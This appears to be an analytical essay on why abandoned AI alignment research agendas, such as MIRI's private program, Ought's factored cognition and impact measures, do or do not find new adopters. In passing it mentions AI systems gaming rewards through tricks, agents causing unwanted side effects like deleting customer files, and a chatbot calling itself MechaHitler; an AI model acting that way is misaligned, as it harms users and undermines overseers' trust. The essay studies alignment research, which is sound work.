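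The 2023 graveyard, in *Appendices to the live agendas*, is longer and consists mostly of ideas. More than half of its 17 entries include a newer name or a pointer to related work. Some agendas were listed prematurely. Debate was included because it had supposedly become "Critiques and ERO" (externalized reasoning oversight, or supervising a model through the reasoning it writes down), but two groups published large debate experiments the following year. The list also includes logical inductors, although Demski still hopes to base a tiling theorem on them. MIRI's agent foundations team was added to the graveyard in 2024, and three of its members now do similar work at Resolution.

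### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

An agenda may lack an adopter because its host published nothing usable, the idea failed, other researchers absorbed it under another name, or nobody had an incentive to pursue it. More than one reason can apply to the same agenda, but each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
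|---|---|---|
| The host published nothing usable | Outsiders know the aim but can't state the next open problem | The notes come out and still nobody uses them |
| The idea failed | People who understood it tried it and can say where it broke | A new group makes it work with modest changes |
| Others absorbed it | Current work asks the same question under a different name | Current work uses the technique but ignores the question |
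| It suited nobody's incentives | The work is public and unrefuted, but nobody will pay for more | A funder offers money and gets no serious applicants |

It is better to check the other three explanations before incentives, which are the easiest explanation because almost any neglected problem looks poorly rewarded in hindsight.

### MIRI's private research program

In 2017, MIRI began a set of research directions separate from its older agent foundations agenda. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under Nate Soares's name, describes them only in outline. The most ambitious aim was a new basis for optimization that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. Gradient descent, which produces most modern AI systems, adjusts a network's numbers little by little until the network performs well, but the result is hard for its makers to read. MIRI's staff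 built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Outsiders could learn little more than that because MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Soares thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them, and researchers had reported thinking more freely at closed retreats.

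MIRI also worried that insights about alignment might help others build more powerful AI. An insight might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, or like probability theory, which played a central part in the discovery of machine learning. MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind it would find.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and could no longer speed up the work of researchers elsewhere. The last of these did not worry Soares much. In the post, Soares mentions having stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and says a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Anyone outside MIRI who was working on tiling in 2018 learned from the post that a solution existed, but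 not what it was.

In 2018, nobody on MIRI's research project expected it to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares thought progress was too slow given how soon very capable AI might arrive, but did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Lack of money was not the cause, since MIRI had received more than $6 million in 2020 and saw no need for a formal fundraiser. Some staff left, while others stayed to try to rescue the work.

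The secrecy policy made more sense for a program that succeeded than for one that failed. Soares expected MIRI's ideas to become short and clear in time, much as Maxwell reduced hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes on electromagnetism to three lines of mathematics, and MIRI could then decide whom to tell. But a failed program leaves only notes. MIRI had never thought its notes worth sharing, and after 2020 its staff had even less reason to write them up.

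MIRI's public work from the same period did better. The 2020 update names Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as some of the most interesting of that work. The agenda has since attracted several funders, and the 2025 review estimates that three people work on it full time. This suggests that publication matters, but the comparison is imperfect because MIRI chose what to release. Kosoy also stayed with the agenda, so much of the later work is continuation rather than adoption.

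The private program most likely found no adopter because MIRI published nothing usable. The idea may also have failed, but nobody outside MIRI can check. Outsiders probably had little incentive to adopt it either, since MIRI guessed that most of them would see the research as having no practical interest. Even if MIRI had published it, a frontier lab would almost certainly have turned it down, though a mathematician with a secure job might have taken it up.

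If MIRI released its notes and code, Soares's three possible causes would lead to different results. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a better-organized team would make quick progress. If the subject is hard, every team would be slow. And if the theory was flawed, a careful reader might identify the mistake.

### Ought and factored cognition

Factored cognition found no adopter, and secrecy can't be the reason, because the nonprofit Ought published its methods, its data and even its judges' written explanations. Ought wanted to know when a group of people can do complex thinking if each of them sees only a small part of the problem. The answer matters for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a plan for training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. In IDA, a person splits a hard question among many copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. A new assistant then learns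 to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats. If hard thinking can't be split into small pieces, IDA can teach an assistant only so much. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* explains that Ought studied this with human participants and no machine learning.

In an experiment that Ought reported in January 2020, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

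The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered a single step. One judge might see the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Another might see one smaller claim and its quotations. A main claim passed only if every step passed. In debate, a closely related method, the judge usually reads the whole argument.

| What the judges had to go on | Accuracy | Share of approved claims that were true | Share of true claims approved |
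|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

About half of the roughly 50 claims were true, so a judge who rejected everything would have been right about half the time. Splitting up the argument helped, but less than the table suggests. Several people judged each step and often disagreed widely, so Ought had to decide how much weight to give the most skeptical judges and how high a rating a step needed. It chose the settings for the table after seeing the data. When it tried three other settings on the longest arguments, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%.

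One false claim that caused trouble was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats" but meant immature adults. This would have been obvious to anyone who read the whole page. Several details made it clear, including that one character was a college graduate, but they were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

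When every step must pass, judges are also more likely to reject a sound argument the longer it is. Suppose they approve a sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A sound argument with four steps would then pass about 66% of the time, and one with 20 steps only about 12%. Ought hoped that much deeper arguments would eventually let untrained judges spot-check experts. That would require far more reliable judgments than Ought got in this experiment.

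Ought then turned to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarize academic papers. The 2024 review gives two ways Elicit is meant to help with safety: it could improve the reasoning of people who work on AI governance and alignment, and it could promote process supervision, which means judging how a system reaches an answer and not only the result. Process supervision gives a system less opportunity to score well by using a trick. It is connected to factored cognition because people can supervise a process only if its steps are small enough to check. But Elicit's users want a good literature review, and don't particularly need to know how finely an argument can be divided.

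Pieces of the idea have reappeared in work on language models. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the compilers of that year's review asked whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition". A reasoning model does solve hard problems by writing out many small steps, but it can read everything it has written so far, whereas Ought hid the rest of the argument from its judges. Labs also train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, which is close to the opposite of process supervision.

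Two other methods are better candidates. MONA, a Google DeepMind method listed in the 2025 review, rewards an agent for steps that an overseer approves in advance, regardless of their later results. Prover-estimator debate also splits a claim into parts and rates each one, which is very close to what Ought's experts and judges did.

Absorption therefore explains most of what happened, but researchers seem to have dropped Ought's own question of how accuracy changes as arguments get deeper. Ought's experiment was too small and exploratory, and its judges too unreliable, to show that the idea failed. Incentives probably contributed to the neglect, since Ought needed 2,722 human judgments to evaluate claims about 51 film reviews. A student could now repeat the experiment cheaply by giving each step to a language model that can't see the other steps, though the texts would have to be new because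 Ebert's reviews are probably in the model's training data. If accuracy rose with depth, researchers dropped the question too early, but if it stayed flat even with consistent judges, those who rely on splitting up arguments today would have reason to worry.

### Impact measures

Impact measures are penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. They are attractive because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two well-known versions. Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes actions that make it harder for the agent to reach other states of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), by Alex Turner and colleagues, generalizes this to the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In a simplified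 form, the agent's reward becomes

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i if it pursued that goal from then on. The sum covers all n auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot on a small grid has to reach a door, and a crate is in the way. It can push the crate into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or walk around it. After subtracting the cost of each step, the direct route is worth 7 and the detour 5. The robot also has three auxiliary goals, which it never has to carry out. (All the numbers are invented.)

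| Auxiliary goal | Value if the robot waits | Value if it pushes the crate |
|---|---|---|
| Crate at the left wall | 6 | 0 |
| Crate at the right wall | 6 | 0 |
| Robot at the window | 6 | 6 |

Pushing the crate changes these values by an average of 4. If λ is 1, the direct route is worth 7 − 4 = 3, and the robot takes the detour without being told that crates matter. This assumes that walking around the crate changes the auxiliary values very little. If λ is 0.25, the direct route is worth 6 and the robot pushes the crate. Designers therefore have to choose λ well, and if it is very high, the robot might do nothing.

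*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Turner and Krakovna do. It explains that if the comparison were with the starting state, the robot could lose reward because somebody else had moved the crate.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so it also penalizes an agent for acquiring abilities it doesn't need. This may be why *Appendices to the live agendas* gives "power aversion" as the new name for impact measures. But the same page lists the state of power aversion, a project at the Center for AI Safety, as unknown, so the new name is weak evidence that anyone had taken up the old work. Turner later studied why agents seek power. The 2025 review lists both Turner and Krakovna at Google DeepMind, where Turner has worked on steering the language model Gemini.

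Their reasons for moving on are uncertain, but the limits of impact measures probably contributed. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that these measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent's surroundings to be observable. On a grid, a program can list every position of the crate. For an agent that browses the web and sends email, it is hard to specify the full state, and harder still to estimate how an email changes the agent's ability to achieve many other goals.

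*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies a different weakness: AUP protects the agent's own options. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit may keep all its options while seriously endangering everyone in the building. The proposal first rules out actions that would harm the people affected, then lets the agent pursue its goal using the actions that remain.

Researchers were still publishing on impact measures in 2025 and 2026. The most direct successor is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, which changes AUP in two ways. It accepts any scoring function in place of the Q-values, which might make the method usable where nobody can calculate Q-values. It also adjusts λ as the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Because its title refers to scalable oversight, someone looking for impact measures could easily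 miss it.

*HarvestBench* (2026) studies the same problem without using the penalty. It tested whether language-model agents would give up some of their reward to avoid killing animals, and found that every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. This is closer to extraction, since it measures one kind of side effect without offering a way to prevent side effects in general.

Impact measures have therefore had some scattered uptake, but none of these papers alone meets the test of lasting work. The original method seems to have failed outside simple environments, and it became less attractive to labs as they turned to language models. Secrecy does not explain the lack of lasting work, because plenty of usable material was public. Incentives may be improving, because any company that sells AI agents has a reason to stop them from deleting a customer's files while completing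 a task.

A good test would run the 2026 version on agents that do ordinary office work. If it prevented damage and the agents still finished their tasks, the main obstacle would have been the old way of calculating the penalty. If the agents could no longer do useful work before they became careful, the idea itself would be the problem. If the method worked but no company used it, incentives would be the best explanation.

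## What predicts who adopts an agenda

In the known cases, an agenda usually goes wherever its leading researchers go, and its other features matter more once those researchers have lost interest in it. Incentives help to explain why philosophers took up the shutdown problem and why labs passed over agent foundations. But the cases don't support treating incentives as the main cause, or using them to predict who will take up an agenda when its host drops it.

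### The incentive argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Adopters reward different things, such as papers that referees will accept or methods that a lab can use.
2. Agendas differ in how much of each they can supply.
3. Researchers mostly work on what their employer or funder rewards.

If all three premises are true, an agenda's features should predict its adopter. The third, which often goes unstated, is the weakest. Demski kept working on trust between agents while living partly on subscriptions, although other work would have paid much more. But few people could do the same, and the premise only needs to hold on average.

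Four features seem most likely to matter:

- **Legibility.** Can outsiders readily judge the problem and progress on it?
- **Time to a first result.** Labs and fellowships need one within months, while a university can wait a year or two.
- **Dependence on large models.** Does the work need models or computing power that few organizations outside the labs have?
- **Concentrated knowledge.** Do only a few people know what a newcomer would have to learn, perhaps because the results are unpublished?

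If only a few people have the knowledge an orphaned agenda requires, only they can adopt it. If the knowledge is public and outsiders can judge the results, labs will probably adopt the agendas that need large models. Of the rest, universities will probably take the slower ones and fellowship scholars the faster ones. If the knowledge is public but outsiders can't judge the results, probably nobody will adopt the agenda.

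### Twelve cases

The table shows each agenda's scores at the time its host published or dropped it. Debate has two rows because different people adopted the theory and the experiments.

| Agenda | Legible | First result | Needs large models | Few know it | Predicted adopter | Actual adopter | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | No | Years | No | No | Nobody | Universities and others, with a narrower question | Partial |
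| Shutdown problem | To decision theorists | A year or two | No | No | Universities | Thornley and other philosophers | Hit |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes | Months | No | No | Universities, fellows | Anthropic and universities | Partial |
| Debate experiments | Yes | Months | Yes | No | Labs | Google DeepMind, and a group from universities and labs | Hit |
| Debate theory | To complexity theorists | A year or two | No | No | Universities | Irving and collaborators | Miss |
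| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Months | No | No | Universities, fellows | Universities, Anthropic and its fellows | Hit |
| Agent foundations | No | Years | No | Yes | Its own researchers | MIRI's former team | Hit |
| Singular learning theory | To statisticians | A year or two | No | No | Universities | Timaeus's leaders, at Resolution | Miss |
| Parameter decomposition | Yes | Months | No | No | Universities, fellows | Sharkey's group, at Goodfire | Miss |
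| Factored cognition | Yes | Months | No | No | Universities, fellows | Nobody | Miss |
| Impact measures | Yes | Months | No | No | Universities, fellows | Authors of scattered papers | Partial |
| MIRI's private program | No | Years | No | Yes | Its own researchers | Nobody | Miss |

The rule got four cases right, three partly right and five wrong, which is poor, especially since the outcomes were already known and anyone could adjust the rule to fit them. It missed on debate theory, singular learning theory and parameter decomposition because the researchers who led that work still wanted to continue and found employers who would let them. Outsiders could have taken up all three from published work.

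Dependence on large models is nearly useless for predicting who adopts an agenda, because only one of the twelve agendas clearly needs them. Anthropic took up weak-to-strong generalization even though the research runs on small models that anyone can download. Labs want methods that fit their models, and don't mind if other people can use them too.

An agenda's legibility is also less fixed than the table suggests. ELK was hard for outsiders to judge until Burns and others at Berkeley turned part of it into a question about how accurately a method could classify statements. Scored on that later version, ELK would count in favor of the incentive argument. It is easy to give this sort of credit when scoring agendas after the event, and this makes the argument look better than it is.

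The cases were also hand-picked from agendas with well-documented histories, so even a perfect fit would not be a test. This selection leaves out agendas that disappeared undocumented and any that a company adopted quietly. A fair test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the headings in the 2025 *Shallow review*. People who did not know the outcomes would score each agenda's features, and someone else would record the adopters a few years later.

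### People, money and merit

One rival explanation is that agendas move with the researchers who work on them. Parameter decomposition supports this, because it moved from a nonprofit to a company with quite different incentives and its research question stayed the same. The shutdown problem is harder to explain this way, since Thornley took it up without having had any part in MIRI's original paper.

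The two explanations work better together. If an agenda's leaders want to continue and can get paid to do so, the agenda goes with them. This covers the three misses above as well as agent foundations, and it helps explain why weak-to-strong generalization reached Anthropic, where Leike and Kirchner had gone. The agenda's features matter mainly when its leaders have moved on to other work, as happened with impact measures. The combined rule still gets factored cognition wrong, and it shares the simple rule's weakness of being based on the cases it explains.

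Future cases could show whether people or incentives have more influence. If incentives matter more, parameter decomposition should drift toward tools that Goodfire's customers will pay for, and agent foundations at Resolution toward language models. If people matter more, both groups should still be asking much the same questions in a few years.

Who adopts an agenda may also depend on funding. The questions that Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant study were little more legible in 2026 than in 2024, but by then a donor was willing to fund an organization that would employ the three researchers. A member of ACS, a Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems, describes a similar case in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field. Early in 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including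 letting them write out their reasoning. It published none of them and worked on the theory of agents composed of other agents. It then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Its funding has increased since the start of 2026, and it is now growing reasonably fast.

The Alignment Project is harder to explain this way. It offered money for work on debate and scalable oversight, yet none of the six projects described earlier clearly takes over a dropped agenda. Funding seems to work better for keeping researchers on a question they already care about than for drawing other researchers to it.

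Finally, an agenda's survival may depend on its merit. Impact measures fit this explanation, since the original method seems to have failed outside simple settings, but factored cognition does not, because it lapsed without anyone showing that it was wrong. Merit may affect how people use an idea more than whether they use it. For instance, after DeepMind got poor results with sparse autoencoders, Nanda and others kept using them, but to explore data.

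### Where research ought to happen

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) formally model the division of research between universities and companies as a trade-off between creative control and focus. University scientists choose how to pursue an idea and accept lower pay in return. A company can direct its scientists to the most profitable work, but has to pay them more to give up that choice.

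Suppose an idea is one step from a product worth V. A scientist who takes the practical approach succeeds with probability p, while any other approach is commercially worthless. After studying the idea, the scientist prefers the practical approach with probability α. A university pays a wage R and lets the scientist choose. A company insists on the practical approach. Working on it against one's preferences is unpleasant enough to require extra pay of z, so a scientist who doesn't yet know which approach will appeal asks for R + (1 − α)z. The expected payoffs are

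University: αpV − R

Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company's payoff is higher when (1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV > z. α cancels because orders matter only when the scientist would have preferred to do something else, and in that case the company gains pV and the order costs z.

For example, if R = 4, z = 20 and both probabilities are one half (invented numbers), the company pays a wage of 14.

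| Value of the product | University's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 36 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 3.5 | 1 |

It is better to leave the scientist alone when the value is below 40. Early research falls below that threshold more often because success at an early stage only earns a chance to attempt the later ones. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug worth $10 billion that takes ten stages to develop. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the last nine, success at the first stage is worth only about $10 million, and the university's lower wages matter much more. In their model, it is never best for a university to take over a line of research from a company.

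They also show that companies can take over too soon. In an eight-stage example, the best plan leaves the first three stages to universities and has a 7.8% chance of producing the product. If companies take over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because companies pay scientists more and hire fewer of them.

There is some evidence that scientists will accept lower pay for more freedom. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20% to 30% less. The discount in Demski's budget fits this pattern. Resolution fits less well because it offers both freedom and high pay. An employer that competes with frontier labs for the same people may have to offer both.

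However, the model describes the efficient allocation of research and does not predict where research will actually go. Its threshold provides a reason to keep agent foundations out of the labs while the work is so far from any application, but gives nobody a reason to fund that work. The value V is also harder to interpret for alignment, because much of the benefit of a safe AI would go to people who are not the developer's customers. A 2010 follow-up, *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* by Aghion, Dewatripont and three others, uses the framework to make predictions, including that private-sector researchers will focus on late-stage projects that lead to patents. Its evidence comes from mouse genetics, and alignment research has no equally convenient sign of how close a project is to being useful.

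### After a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) measured what happens to a field when it suddenly loses a leader. It covered 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin used a text-matching program to find similar papers, and treated each group as a small subfield.

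The study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 whose stars were still alive. It chose the comparison subfields by matching papers by the stars who died to papers by living stars of about the same age, published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. The estimated effect is the change in output after a death, minus the change in the comparison subfields over the same period.

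Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5.2%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The fall among collaborators had little effect on the total because they had been writing only about 11% of the papers.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They wrote about its main topics, but mostly without building on the star's work. The number of new papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%. The increase was larger when the star who died was more highly cited. Few of the stars had recently sat on grant panels or edited journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a prominent figure.

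An orphaned agenda might therefore attract better newcomers than its founders expect, but closing a team differs from a scientist's death. The leader often takes the agenda to a new employer, which may leave no vacancy for outsiders. The whole team can lose its salaries at once, whereas a dead scientist's collaborators at other universities keep theirs. Outsiders can also take a closure as a sign that the host no longer thought the work worth paying for, but a death from cancer is no evidence about the quality of the research.

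The life sciences also have far more potential newcomers. American medical schools and academic medical centers had over 200,000 faculty in 2015, while only a handful of people have ever worked on tiling. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and note that biomedicine rarely has the very small teams found in pure mathematics. Agent foundations is much closer to pure mathematics than to biomedicine.

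Impact measures may be the best parallel in alignment, because their main inventors stayed in the field but turned to other problems. Newcomers have brought different tools, such as the formal guarantee in the 2026 version of the penalty, but so far too few have arrived to make up for the loss of the inventors' work.

### Legible and illegible problems

If people adopt work on legible problems more readily, the field may be putting its effort in the wrong place. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that work on the most legible problems could even be harmful. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to allow an AI's release until the problem was solved. If an AI has an illegible problem, they might allow its release because they don't know the problem is there. Solving a legible problem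 therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

Suppose a company is holding back a model because it might help terrorists make a biological weapon. The model also reasons badly about unfamiliar moral questions, but nobody in charge has noticed. A safety team builds a reliable filter that removes the weapons danger. That danger was real, but it was also the only thing delaying the release, so the company releases the model with its moral reasoning still flawed.

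Dai concludes that it is usually better to work on illegible problems, meaning those that leaders can't see, and that explaining one to leaders is almost as good as solving it. Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the danger that a few actors will gain too much power in an economy run by AI, and the need for AI to be competent at philosophy before people can safely rely on it for alignment research. Dai expects illegible problems to be obscure to researchers and funders as well, which would mean that the agendas that least need adopters find them most easily.

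The most damaging reply is that leaders may not wait for legible problems to be solved. A commenter pointed out that companies already release models with visible, unsolved alignment problems. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders would release a model with or without the solution, solving a legible problem makes the model safer without speeding up its release.

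Dai answers a similar objection by narrowing the argument to problems that are likely to delay a release. This makes the argument harder to refute but much less general, since nobody has shown how many problems are of that kind. Dai also considers Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to gain the skills for a less legible one. For example, they might have to learn to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

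### The turn to pragmatism

Christiano's early work is central to the dispute over whether incentives have changed the field's research. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers at the leading companies did much to make AI more capable while describing their work as safety. They had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but it is easy to invent a story in which almost any project serves that plan, and people tend to believe stories that justify prestigious, well-paid work. Ngo calls the result "pragmatic alignment" and admits he was drawn to OpenAI partly by money and prestige.

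The main evidence comes from scalable oversight. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal for it, and Irving's was debate. Their engineering work was mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. RLHF was supposed to be a first step toward the more ambitious methods. According to Ngo, those methods mostly never came, and OpenAI made only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight, neither of which went very far.

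RLHF became part of AI companies' products. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from an ordinary fine-tuned model more than 100 times as large. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of RLHF, because the smaller model had been trained to please raters like those who judged the answers. Christiano maintains that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF.

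If Ngo is right, this was extraction by the people who proposed the original agenda. The incentive argument would then need a stronger third premise, that a lab's rewards change what researchers believe is important as well as what they work on.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that good scientists would have made the same choice, because researchers need to understand a simple method before they try a complicated one. If debate had seemed to work in 2018, nobody could have known whether the arguments had helped or just the human ratings. The team head also noted that many of the faults that make AI products less useful are alignment failures, so almost any progress on alignment will have commercial value. To show that the work did harm, Ngo would have to weigh the faster progress against benefits such as models that mostly don't cause havoc. Ngo doubts that anyone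 can reliably compare the present with a world without the work.

If careful science and commercial pressure would both lead researchers to start with RLHF, their starting there is no evidence for either explanation, which is a serious problem for the incentive argument. Their later work is more informative. Irving developed the theory of debate further after leaving the labs, which is some evidence that this work was hard to do in a lab. But Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on the same theory at Google DeepMind, so it was clearly possible.

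Some researchers have also left speculative work because they no longer think it is needed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025, believing that current methods would be enough. The following month, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who had put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 40–50%, lowered it to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If many others agree with them, speculative agendas will lose researchers no matter what employers reward. Ngo's account suggests that this belief is convenient for people paid to improve current methods, but Garriga-Alonso gave up a job because of it.
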